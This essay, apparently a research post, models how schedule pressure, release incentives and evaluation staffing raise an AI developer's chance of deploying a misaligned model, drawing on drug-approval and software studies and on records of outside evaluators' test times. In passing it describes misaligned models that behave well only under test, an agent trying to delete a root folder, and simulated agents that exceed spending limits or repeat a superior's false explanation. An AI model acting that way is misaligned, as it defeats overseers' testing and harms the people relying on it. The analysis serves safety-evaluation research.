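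Accounts of how AI companies work tend to have the opposite gap. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how, under commercial pressure, safety evaluations become obstacles and safety researchers' concerns may not influence the people who decide on deployment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines how an organisation's supervision of an AI system could lead to unsafe decisions. Both analyses are qualitative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says competition may affect evaluation and the timing of deployment, among other things, but cautions that analysts have to establish those effects in each setting.

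In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) searched for a risk formula that explicitly includes how people, technology and organisations interact, and found none. Their search terms, such as "AI safety assessment", would have missed SAM and WPAM, which have included organisational factors in risk calculations since the 1990s. They propose multiplying the whole risk by a number between 0 and 2, which is low when an AI system, its operators and the surrounding organisation work well together. Their example is a system for refuelling with liquid hydrogen, and they do not discuss companies that develop AI.

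No published model appears to link schedule pressure, evaluation staffing and release incentives to the probability that an AI developer releases a misaligned model. The parts of such a model exist separately, and combining them takes little mathematics.

### A small model with invented numbers

Suppose a developer evaluates candidate models one at a time and decides whether to deploy each one. Its managers set a normal or tight schedule and face a weak or strong incentive to release. In an influence diagram, one arrow runs from the schedule to whether testers shorten the evaluation, and a second runs from there to whether they detect misalignment. A third runs from the release incentive to whether executives override a warning. All the numbers in the following table are invented.

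| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a candidate is misaligned (q) | 0.10 |
| Chance that a full evaluation detects the misalignment | 0.80 |
| Chance that a shortened evaluation detects it | 0.50 |
| Chance that testers shorten the evaluation on a normal schedule | 0.2 |
| Chance that they shorten it on a tight schedule | 0.7 |
| Chance of an override (o) under a weak release incentive | 0.05 |
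| Chance of an override (o) under a strong release incentive | 0.25 |

The detection probability, d, is an average over full and shortened evaluations. On a normal schedule it is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74, and on a tight one it is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.59. The chance of a misaligned release adds misses and overrides together, as in the garage:

P(misaligned release) = q × [(1 − d) + d × o].

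This is SAM's formula, with the schedule and the incentive as management decisions and the shortened tests and overrides as the actions.

Take 1,000 candidates on a tight schedule with a weak release incentive. A hundred are misaligned. Testers shorten the evaluation for 70 of these and miss 35, then miss another 6 of the 30 that get a full evaluation, which makes 41 misses. They detect the other 59, and executives override the warning for 5% of those, or about 3. So the developer releases about 44 misaligned models, or 4.4% of all candidates. The same calculation for every combination gives these results:

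| Schedule | Release incentive | Misses per 1,000 candidates | Overrides per 1,000 | Chance of a misaligned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Weak | 26.0 | 3.7 | 3.0% |
| Tight | Weak | 41.0 | 3.0 | 4.4% |
| Normal | Strong | 26.0 | 18.5 | 4.5% |
| Tight | Strong | 41.0 | 14.8 | 5.6% |

A tight schedule and a strong incentive each raise the risk by about half. A single multiplier of the kind Flehmig and colleagues propose would therefore be about 1.5 for either company, although the one with the tight schedule needs more time for testing and the one with the strong incentive needs some restraint on its executives.

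The two pressures together multiply the risk by 1.9, compared with 3.5 in the tanker example. The increase is smaller because a tanker accident required two failures, while at the AI developer either a missed detection or an overridden warning is enough. As in the garage example, fewer detections also leave fewer warnings to override. When a company with a strong incentive also tightens its schedule, the number of overrides falls from 18.5 to 14.8, so an auditor who counted overrides would wrongly conclude that the company had become more careful.

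These are chances per candidate. If a developer evaluated six candidates a year and the cases were independent, its chance of at least one misaligned release in a year would be 17% without pressure and 29% with both pressures. The cases would probably not be independent, because successive models share methods, data and testers. That would make at least one misaligned release less likely than calculated here, but several in a row more likely.

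Evaluation staffing has no row in the table of inputs because it could affect several of them. With more testers, a team on a tight schedule might shorten 40% of its evaluations instead of 70%, which would reduce the risk from 4.4% to 3.5%. With more skilled testers, a shortened evaluation might detect 65% of misaligned models instead of 50%, which would reduce the risk to 3.4%. Independent testers might also make overrides less common, because executives may find it harder to ignore a result that outsiders know about.

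The release incentive could also affect the schedule. Suppose 30% of candidates have tight schedules at a company with a weak incentive and 90% at a company with a strong one. The risk is then 3.4% at the first company and 5.5% at the second. Tighter schedules account for 33% of this increase if the analyst changes the override probability first, and 41% if the analyst changes the schedules first. Gan finds a similar dependence on order in the model of the race. Removing the competition for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination if that change is made first, but 65% when averaged over both orders.

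### When the chance of misalignment cancels out

The hardest input to estimate may be q, but it doesn't affect the ratio of two policies' risks as long as both policies leave it unchanged. With a weak release incentive, the developer releases 29.7% of misaligned candidates on a normal schedule and 43.95% on a tight one, so the tight schedule multiplies the risk by 1.48 whether one candidate in ten is misaligned or one in a thousand. An analyst can therefore rank such policies and estimate their relative risk without knowing how common misalignment is.

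A manager deciding whether a delay is worthwhile still needs to know q. Moving from a tight to a normal schedule prevents about 14 misaligned releases per 1,000 candidates if q is 0.10, but about one per 7,000 if q is 0.001.

The ratio also changes if schedule pressure makes misalignment more common. A company in a hurry may cut short alignment training or stop investigating why an earlier version misbehaved. If this raises q from 0.10 to 0.13, the risk under the tight schedule rises from 4.4% to 5.7%, and its ratio to the baseline rises from 1.5 to 1.9. Nearly half of the increase over the baseline then comes from worse training, which a risk model that covered only testing would leave out.

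Srivastava and Sah (2026) rely on a similar separation in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They calculate the expected loss from an automated system by multiplying the chance that it fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average size of the harm. To do this, they assume that the level of automation does not affect the chance of failure. They consider this reasonable where separate teams develop and deploy the system, but less so if, for instance, companies test their most automated systems more rigorously. The separation is harder to defend at an AI developer, because one launch date may limit the time for both training and testing.

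Their main example also shows how easily a simple formula can give a misleading number. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah divide this loss by $500 million, the most they think the firm could have lost, and then by 0.9, for the level of automation. They infer that the software had a 98% chance of failing. But the formula gives the average loss over many deployments, and Knight Capital's loss happened once. Software with a 1% chance of failing could have caused the same loss. Similarly, we could infer little about q from one misaligned release.

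### When the tests are weak

The invented tests are fairly good, since a full evaluation detects 80% of misaligned models. Suppose instead that a full evaluation detects only 20% of them and a shortened one 15%. The detection probability is then 0.19 on a normal schedule and 0.165 on a tight one. With a weak release incentive, the chance of a misaligned release is 8.2% on the normal schedule and 8.4% on the tight one. The tight schedule raises the risk by only about 3% in relative terms, compared with 48% with the better tests.

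A strong incentive on a normal schedule would raise the chance of releasing a misaligned model by about 5%. With the weaker tests, even a company that never shortened an evaluation or overrode a warning would release a misaligned model 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% with the better tests. Rushing the weaker tests makes little difference because testers would find little even with more time. So if a developer found that rushing its evaluations barely changed the results, its short tests could be excellent or its long ones nearly useless.

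In the extreme case, extra tests don't help detect misalignment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) presents a formal model of this case, in which a misaligned AI may behave perfectly throughout testing and misbehave only after it sees evidence that it is in real use.

Real candidates might include both kinds of misalignment. Suppose half of the misaligned models have the better detection rates and half have the worse ones. With a weak incentive, the overall risk is 5.6% on a normal schedule and 6.4% on a tight one, an increase of 15%. On the normal schedule, almost three quarters of the misaligned models released are the hard-to-detect kind. An analyst who estimated detection rates from known failures would probably have learned mostly about the easier kind, and so would overestimate both the quality of the tests and the benefit of giving testers more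 time.

### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to see how much the answer changes. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the rest keep their original values. The ranges, like the inputs, are invented. "No pressure" means a normal schedule and a weak incentive, and "both pressures" means a tight schedule and a strong incentive.

| Input and range | Risk with no pressure | Risk with both pressures | Ratio |
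|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment, 0.02 to 0.30 | 0.6% to 8.9% | 1.1% to 16.7% | 1.9 throughout |
| Detection by a full evaluation, 0.60 to 0.95 | 4.5% to 1.8% | 6.0% to 5.2% | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Detection by a shortened evaluation, 0.25 to 0.70 | 3.4% to 2.6% | 6.9% to 4.5% | 2.0 to 1.7 |
| Chance of shortening on a tight schedule, 0.3 to 0.9 | 3.0% | 4.7% to 6.0% | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Chance of an override under a strong incentive, 0.10 to 0.60 | 3.0% | 4.7% to 7.6% | 1.6 to 2.6 |

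The chance of misalignment has by far the largest effect on the level of risk but doesn't affect the ratio, which depends most on the quality of the full evaluation. A company with an excellent full evaluation has the most to lose by shortening it or ignoring the result, so better tests make good management more valuable.

The formula's structure can matter as much as its inputs. The formula assumes that a withheld model is never released, but a developer would more likely retrain it and try again. Suppose engineers retrain every withheld model once, and retraining removes the misalignment half the time. If the second evaluation is as good as the first, the risk rises from 3.0% to 4.0% without pressure and from 5.6% to 6.8% with both pressures. It would rise further if retraining taught some models to behave well only during tests.

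The formula also leaves out false alarms, because a developer that releases a sound model despite a warning has not made a misaligned deployment. But false alarms could change how executives respond to warnings. Suppose the evaluation wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Of 1,000 candidates on a normal schedule, testers flag 90 sound models and 74 misaligned ones, so more than half the warnings are wrong. Executives who noticed this might override more warnings even if their pay and their competitors stayed the same. An analyst who attributed every override to the release incentive would overestimate its effect.

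Neither change would show up in a table that varied only the inputs, and Jackson and colleagues count the validation of AI risk models among the field's open questions. The algebra does at least show what evidence to look for. A tight schedule raises the chance of a misaligned release by

q × (0.80 − 0.50) × (0.7 − 0.2) × (1 − o),

which is 1.4 percentage points when the release incentive is weak. The first bracket is how much detection suffers when testers shorten an evaluation, and the second is how much more often they shorten one when time is scarce. If either difference is zero, a tight schedule has no effect on misses, however much pressure the testers feel.

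## Does schedule pressure make safety testing miss more?

A tight schedule causes more misses only if testers shorten or narrow an evaluation when time is scarce and the cut-down evaluation finds less. Neither is certain, because testers might work through the weekend and finish everything before the launch, or they might drop only tests that never find anything. Most of the evidence on whether schedule pressure leads to more misses comes from other industries, while public records from AI developers mainly cover how long testers get.

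### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews trial results before a company may sell a new drug, and has worked to deadlines since the 1990s. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Companies seldom withdraw drugs, so the estimates were imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. The tight schedule in the worked model multiplied the risk by about 1.5, which is near the bottom of that range.

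FDA staff disputed the result. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals cluster before deadlines and that the drugs approved then have more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged that analysis too in *Time Enough for Safety*.

One reason for doubt is that difficult drugs take longer to review. A reviewer may approve an easy drug early and keep a worrying one until the last week before the deadline. The worrying drug would then be approved late and have more safety problems even if nobody had hurried.

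*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this problem by using dates that have little to do with the drug. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the pattern is strongest for the drugs that regulators rushed most. Reviewers could still be choosing which drugs to approve before a holiday, but they would probably choose the easy cases, which should make the rushed drugs look safer.

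I would take this as fairly good evidence that deadlines can make an approval process worse, and weaker evidence about testing.

FDA reviewers read results that other people have collected, so a deadline shortens their review but not the trials. This makes them more like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than like the testers. The studies also link deadlines to later harm without observing which checks the reviewers dropped. Some of the harm may come from overrides, where a reviewer knew about a side effect and approved the drug anyway.

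### Programmers in a hurry

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure produced more per hour but did lower-quality work. If safety testers respond the same way, a team with half the usual time will get through more than half of its tests but run them less carefully.

Kuutila and colleagues point out that most models for estimating costs or simulating projects assume that a compressed schedule increases the total hours needed. The gain in productivity contradicts this assumption. An analyst who used it would overestimate how many tests a hurried team drops, and might overlook the tests that the team runs badly.

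Researchers most often detected the effects of time pressure during quality assurance, the stage of a software project that most resembles a safety evaluation. The pressure usually came from a mistake in estimating costs. At an AI developer, managers may instead set an early deadline on purpose, and testers may respond differently if they know their managers could move it.

Mild schedule pressure may do little harm. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) describes a case study in which Nan and Harter found that too much and too little budget and schedule pressure both shifted development effort in the same direction, so the effect did not simply grow with the pressure. But this result concerns effort, and a moderate deadline could increase faults without changing effort. At an AI developer, slack in the plan could plausibly absorb the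 first few lost days, and testers would drop tests only after the slack was gone. The worked model can't represent this because it has only a single step from a normal to a tight schedule.

### How long outside evaluators get

Press reports started the public argument about how long AI developers spend testing their models. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from months previously. The company said that more efficient methods, including automated tests, had reduced the time it needed.

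"Test time" can mean several things for the same model. Outside experts began attacking successive versions of GPT-4o in early March, about two and a half months before the launch, according to the system card quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public statements up to April 2026. So the model may have had both a long period of exploratory attacks and a hurried week of formal tests.

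The compiler used Claude Opus 4.6 to do the research and spot-checked the results. The entries below are among those with a stated duration.

| Release | Outside evaluator | Time stated |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" according to METR |
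| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

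These figures don't show a steady decline, and they come from evaluators who do different work. But they do look short compared with the minimum of 20 business days given as appropriate for most evaluation methods in the European Union's code of practice. The GPT-5 evaluation came closest, with METR receiving a first version four weeks before the release and working on it for three weeks.

Two of the entries show signs that haste affected the work. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one. This is about the most direct example in the public record of limited time narrowing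 an evaluation.

It is still hard to estimate from the table how much more often testers shorten an evaluation when time is scarce. An outside group may have few days because the launch is close, because its own staff are busy, or because the developer wants only a quick check on work its employees have done for months. Releases without a published duration may also differ from those in the table. Days of access will also become less informative now that some evaluators work inside the companies, where they may see a model long before anyone sets a launch date.

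### What more days would find

According to the Financial Times, a person who tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI's tests missed unwanted behaviour in the long-horizon model to which it paused access in 2026, and this may be a similar case for misalignment. In both cases, though, the testers may have needed a different test rather than more time.

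An analyst would want a curve showing the share of serious problems that testers have found after each day of work. No developer appears to have published one for misalignment. An invented curve shows why its shape matters. Suppose testing could eventually reveal 90% of misaligned models, and each week reveals half of those that it could still reveal. The detection probability is then

d = 0.9 × (1 − 0.5^w),

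where w is the number of weeks. It comes to 45% after one week, 68% after two, 79% after three and 84% after four. Two extra weeks would add 34 percentage points to a one-week evaluation but only 4 to a four-week one. With one candidate in ten misaligned and a weak release incentive, the extra fortnight would prevent about 32 misaligned releases per 1,000 candidates in the first case and 4 in the second.

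The 0.9 is the upper limit for this kind of testing, and it would be lower if some models behaved well whenever they might be under test.

OpenAI's reply about automation fits the formula too. If automated tests double the work done per day, a company could halve its test time without missing more. This is credible for tests that can run in parallel, such as thousands of short conversations, but less so for faults that take time to develop. A thousand copies of a model working for one day would not reveal what a single copy does in its second week. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects more capable models to have more problems of this sort, for example when many copies work together, when tasks are long or when a model has a memory.

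Automation could therefore make an evaluation both faster and worse. A company that measured its tests by how quickly they found familiar problems would see a clear improvement and might shorten the evaluation just as the important problems began taking longer to appear.

### A compulsory wait before internal use

In November 2026, annawang proposed a legally required minimum testing period. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days, initially 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use that version internally only for safety testing. The auditor could make an exception for one named version in an emergency. Training could continue during the wait, because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

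At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a narrower measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would make developers wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

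The difference in scope matters for misaligned deployment. Häggström (2026) quotes the 14-day commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic promises only not to use the new model for research that improves the capabilities of later ones, so staff could use it for other work on the first day. The commitment protects the next model from a misaligned predecessor for two weeks, but unlike annawang's rule, it doesn't guarantee testers two weeks before the first internal use.

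In the worked model, such a rule would weaken the arrow from the schedule to shortened evaluations. If testers on a tight schedule shortened 20% of evaluations instead of 70%, the chance of a misaligned release would fall from 4.4% to 3.0%. Several things could reduce the benefit:

- The wait guarantees time but no work. Managers could move testers to another project and let the days pass.
- Pressure could shift to training. A company that wants the clock to start sooner may cut short its alignment training.
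- Acting on a warning would cost more. If engineers retrain a model, its fingerprint changes and the wait begins again, so executives might prefer to override. In the worked model, overrides would have to rise from 5% to 24% of warnings to cancel the whole benefit.

The minimum could also become a deadline. A company that knows it may use a model on day 11 will probably plan to, and a team that needs 15 days may face pressure it would not have felt without the rule. Drug regulators face a similar problem, and the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief on the study by Cohen and colleagues, outlines an alternative in which regulators put some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. For AI models, that would mean re-examining the releases with the most hurried evaluations instead of delaying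 all releases equally.

Much of the debate has been about whether the wait would slow AI development enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Using the same forecasting group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. But even a wait that is too short to slow AI development enough could give testers time to find a fault, a benefit these forecasts don't cover.

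Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a developer to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Users would then find problems that testers had missed. The rule would allow some misaligned models to be deployed in order to catch them before they influence the next generation. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public releases unless companies also delay development and internal use.

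A compulsory wait would create differences in test time that don't depend on how worried the staff were. annawang's rule would cover a model family once it became substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Researchers could compare models just above that line, which have to wait, with similar models just below it. They would need many releases to learn much this way, and developers would have a reason to argue that their models fell below the line.

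Even one company's 14-day trial could help if testers recorded when they found each serious problem and how many hours of work it took. The hours matter because if a team runs quick automated tests in the first week and slow ones in the second, the dates when it finds problems will partly reflect that schedule. If the slow tests were still finding new problems on day 14, the company would have evidence that 14 days was too short.

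## How does evaluation staffing affect what is found and reported?

A compulsory wait gives testers time, but what they find and report also depends on staffing. The number of testers affects how many tests they can run and review, their skill affects what they recognise in the results, and their independence from people who could punish them for bad news affects what they tell their superiors.

To put these into the worked model, let c be the chance that testers run a test that would expose the misalignment and read its result. Let s be the chance that they then recognise the problem, and r the chance that they report it to the executives who decide on release. The detection probability d is c × s. The developer withholds a misaligned model only if all of this happens and nobody overrides the warning, so

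P(misaligned release) = q × [1 − c × s × r × (1 − o)].

When r is 1, this is the earlier formula. Because the factors multiply, improving the smallest one usually helps most. If c is 0.5 and the other two are 0.9, a warning reaches the executives 41% of the time. Raising c by 0.1 increases that to 49%, while raising s by 0.1 increases it to only 45%.

### Warnings that nobody reads

Suppose automated tests of a new model produce 12 warnings a week, such as transcripts in which the model seems to deceive a user. Two evaluators can each investigate 5 a week, so the backlog grows by 2 a week. After four weeks, the team has investigated 40 of the 48 warnings. If only one warning reveals that the model is misaligned, and it is equally likely to be any of the 48, c is 40/48, or 0.83. With s at 0.80, full reporting and a weak release incentive, the chance of a misaligned release is 3.7%, compared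 with 2.4% if the team had investigated every warning.

A third evaluator would raise capacity to 15 warnings a week and remove nearly all of the backlog, so a fourth would add almost nothing. A study comparing headcounts across companies would average companies that need another evaluator with companies that don't, and could find that staffing hardly matters even if one more evaluator would make a large difference at some companies.

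Queues also form when capacity is sufficient on average, because warnings arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, where a team handles one warning at a time, the average time from a warning to the end of its investigation is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

A team that can handle 10 warnings a week takes, on average, half a week to resolve each one if 8 arrive per week, one week if 9 arrive and two weeks if 9.5 arrive. At 9.5 a week, many of the warnings from the two weeks before a launch would still be unresolved on launch day, although a manager might be pleased to see evaluators busy 95% of the time.

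The order in which evaluators review warnings also affects what they find. If the two evaluators review warnings in the order they arrive, the eight they never reach all come from the last five days of testing, when faults that take weeks to develop would show up. Reviewing the most serious warnings first would help if whoever sorts them can tell which are serious.

More testing can make detection less likely. Suppose new automated tests make misalignment easier to recognise, raising s to 0.90, but also double the number of warnings to 96. The evaluators still read only 40, so the detection probability falls from 0.67 to 0.38. An unread warning counts as a miss because nobody at the company learned of the problem, even if an investigator might later find the evidence in the files.

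### Simulating an overloaded team

Researchers at Stanford combined PRA with the Virtual Design Team, a simulator of engineering projects. *Methods and Benefits of Integrating the Virtual Design Team* (Chachere 2004) points out that SAM relies on experts to predict how a project team will perform, and that project managers are notoriously bad at this. They overlook "hidden work", the coordination and troubleshooting that plans leave out. Overloaded workers then stop answering messages, so their colleagues lack information and more problems arise. *Improving Project Performance by Predicting Engineering Impacts on Operations Failure Risks* (Chachere 2005) describes how an unqualified team leaves problems unhandled, causing product flaws that lead to failure in use.

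The fullest version is in *Quantitative Method for Analyzing Engineering Defect Risks in Novel Projects* (Chachere, 2009). The analyst interviews managers about each team's size, skill, experience and supervisor, and about each task's length, difficulty and links to other tasks, then enters most of these as high, medium or low. The simulator goes through the project about a day's work at a time. After each piece of work, the simulated worker may raise an exception, meaning a suspicion that the work is faulty, and someone decides whether to redo it, patch it or carry on. When supervisors fall far behind, these decisions come too late and the faults stay in.

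For each task, the simulation produces a degree of verification, v, the share of the work that either raised no exception or that somebody successfully redid. If 30 of 100 hours' work raises exceptions and the team redoes 20 of those hours, v is 0.9. Experts supply the chance that the work is free of defects in the best case, when v is 1, and in the worst case, when v is 0. The model interpolates between them:

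P(no defect) = worst + v × (best − worst).

With invented values of 0.70 and 0.95, the chance of a defect is 7.5%. If the team had been too busy to redo anything, v would be 0.7 and the chance would be 12.5%. The model then draws a number of defects at random and lowers the reliability of the affected components, and the result is used as input to an ordinary PRA. One team's bad work can affect several components, so those components may fail together, like the two pumps that shared a maintenance crew.

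Chachere tried the method on a hypothetical satellite and a proposed Stanford dormitory with rooftop solar panels. Extra copies of the satellite's main equipment made the design harder and caused more defects, but they still raised its average life from 4.8 years with one copy to 6.0 with two and 6.9 with four. For the dormitory, the model predicted that the solar system would be out of action 6.5% of the time if designed by a highly skilled team and 8.9% if designed by a low-skilled one. The skilled team was worth hiring only if it charged less than about 10% extra. A professor who had collaborated with Chachere on the dormitory judged the solar figures plausible, but nobody compared them with a finished building.

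The simulator had some successes, such as identifying organisational faults at the developer of a Lockheed satellite's cabling, but Chachere acknowledges that nobody had rigorously evaluated its accuracy. The work therefore shows that an analyst can calculate how staffing could lead to failure, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect.

For an AI developer, an exception would be an odd test result, and the supervisor would be whoever decides whether to investigate it. A simulation could show how a backlog at one overworked safety lead spreads to teams that look well staffed. But the simulator was built for fairly routine projects, so it is less suited to modeling the search for a form of deception that no one has seen before. Its workers also raise exceptions by chance and never keep quiet to protect their jobs, so r is always 1 in the worked model's terms.

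### What product developers notice

Skill depends partly on what people think to look for. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different IBM product teams who build AI agents for users. The interviewers asked which risks the developers noticed, why they ranked some above others, and how they had tried to control one of them.

The developers were most aware of risks that could stop their product working. Nineteen talked about inaccurate models, whose errors compound over a long task. Eight were concerned that an agent might break the rules set for it, the concern closest to misalignment. In one case, the cybersecurity team flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder. Nine said agents were too new for the company to have established guidance or experienced colleagues to ask.

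On motivation and ability, these were among the obstacles they described:

| Obstacle to reducing a risk | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Engineering cost | 22 |
| Controls that are themselves unreliable | 17 |
| Limited responsibility for the source of the risk | 15 |
| Lack of mature controls | 13 |
| Loss of performance | 12 |
| Difficulty of assessing the risk | 10 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
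| Time pressure | 9 |

These figures count the developers who mentioned each subject in an interview, so they don't show that engineering cost matters more than twice as much as time pressure, or that the other 26 developers had plenty of time. But they do suggest that a model of deadlines alone would omit several reasons why people don't address a known risk. Limited responsibility is a good one to include, since managers can change it without hiring anyone.

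How far these findings apply to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic depends on the employee's role. Those companies employ people to look for dangerous behaviour full-time, and they probably need less persuading to do so than a product team with a client waiting. The findings on motivation may apply better to engineers who would have to fix the problems evaluators find, or who build agents for colleagues to use. The problems of ability probably apply to evaluators too. Some IBM developers had no reliable way to tell whether an agent's behaviour was correct, and many checked one AI system with another that could fail in similar ways. Both problems could be worse with a model more capable than any the testers have seen.

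The sample may also make the industry look better than it is. Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on risks, at a company with an AI ethics board, so developers elsewhere may notice less.

### Who can afford to report a problem

An evaluator who finds misalignment has to report it to people who would rather launch, and organisations tend to filter out bad news before it reaches senior staff. If one serious finding in ten never reaches the executives, the chance of a misaligned release rises from 3.0% to 3.7% on a normal schedule with a weak incentive. A release after a lost finding still counts as an override under the definitions used so far, because the evaluation did reveal the problem. But the executives don't know they are overriding anything, and the minutes of their meeting would show a clean result.

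Outside evaluators are one remedy, since a developer can't dismiss them or withhold their bonuses. But the developer does control their access, as with Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator that sells its services to developers may also lose a client by writing a harsh report. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. The UK AI Security Institute has government funding. Both still need developers to let them test the next model before its release.

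Outside evaluators with more access to a model may detect more but also be less free to publish what they find. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR said its other reports did not need such approval. The organisations now working inside OpenAI face the same trade-off, and how much the public learns from their work depends largely on what they may say without permission.

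The limits on what employees may tell outsiders became a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

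The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict sensitive information, including from people it works with. But the effect on r depends on what the remaining staff believe. If they conclude that contact with an outside evaluator could get them fired, they may say less even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Or they might conclude that the rules are clear and that an approved channel is safe to use, particularly since METR began working inside the company soon afterwards. Evidence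 would have to come from the staff, such as how many concerns they raised before and after the dismissals.

### When AI agents do the work

AI agents could remove the backlog in the queue example, since a company can run as many copies as it can pay for. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks without help. For assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models. Safety testing involves both monitoring and building new tools, so an average success rate would be a poor guide to any one part of it.

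Agents may also shift the backlog to checking their work instead of eliminating it. At the October rate, 54 out of 100 tasks need help or fail, compared with 77 in March. If staff respond to the improvement by handing over 300 tasks, 162 will need attention, and someone will have to identify them.

Deadlines can affect AI workers too. In *EAIR* (October 2026), Ma, Shukla and colleagues built simulated workplaces staffed by AI agents. In one, a coordinating agent had to send a contract to one of three reviewing agents. Only the legal reviewer could read the company policy needed to spot the most important fault, but the researchers had told it to give a cautious estimate of several days for its review. Under a tight deadline, the coordinator sent the contract to a different reviewer in 23 of 30 runs. Without the deadline, it did so in 6 of 30, and the average score for finding the fault, on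 a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.38 to 0.72.

The reviewers' own 12-hour limit stayed the same throughout, so the deadline caused harm by changing who got the work. In the worked model, a tight schedule makes testers shorten an evaluation, whereas here it led to a complete review by the wrong reviewer, a problem that would not appear in a record of hours worked. The size of the effect is partly due to the design, which made the expert look slow, and applying it directly to a safety team would be a mistake.

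Removing pressure also did not always improve the work. In another simulated workplace, agents passed notes about a discount to one another and then emailed the customer. Without time pressure, emails that misstated the discount's status fell from 9 in 30 runs to 5, but accurate emails also fell, from 12 to 8, because the agents more often sent nothing. Even under mild pressure to meet performance targets, customer-service agents jointly exceeded a shared spending limit in 21 of 30 runs, compared with 26 under strong pressure.

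The same experiment also provides evidence about reviewers' independence. Ma and colleagues gave reviewing agents a false explanation that blamed a supplier for a technical failure. When the explanation came from an intern, the reviewers publicly blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs. When it came from a vice-president who controlled their staffing and performance ratings, they did so in 20% of runs. They looked at less evidence and came to believe the false explanation, and hardly ever published something they privately disbelieved. Across all versions of the test, all 42 reviewers who opened no records reached the wrong conclusion.

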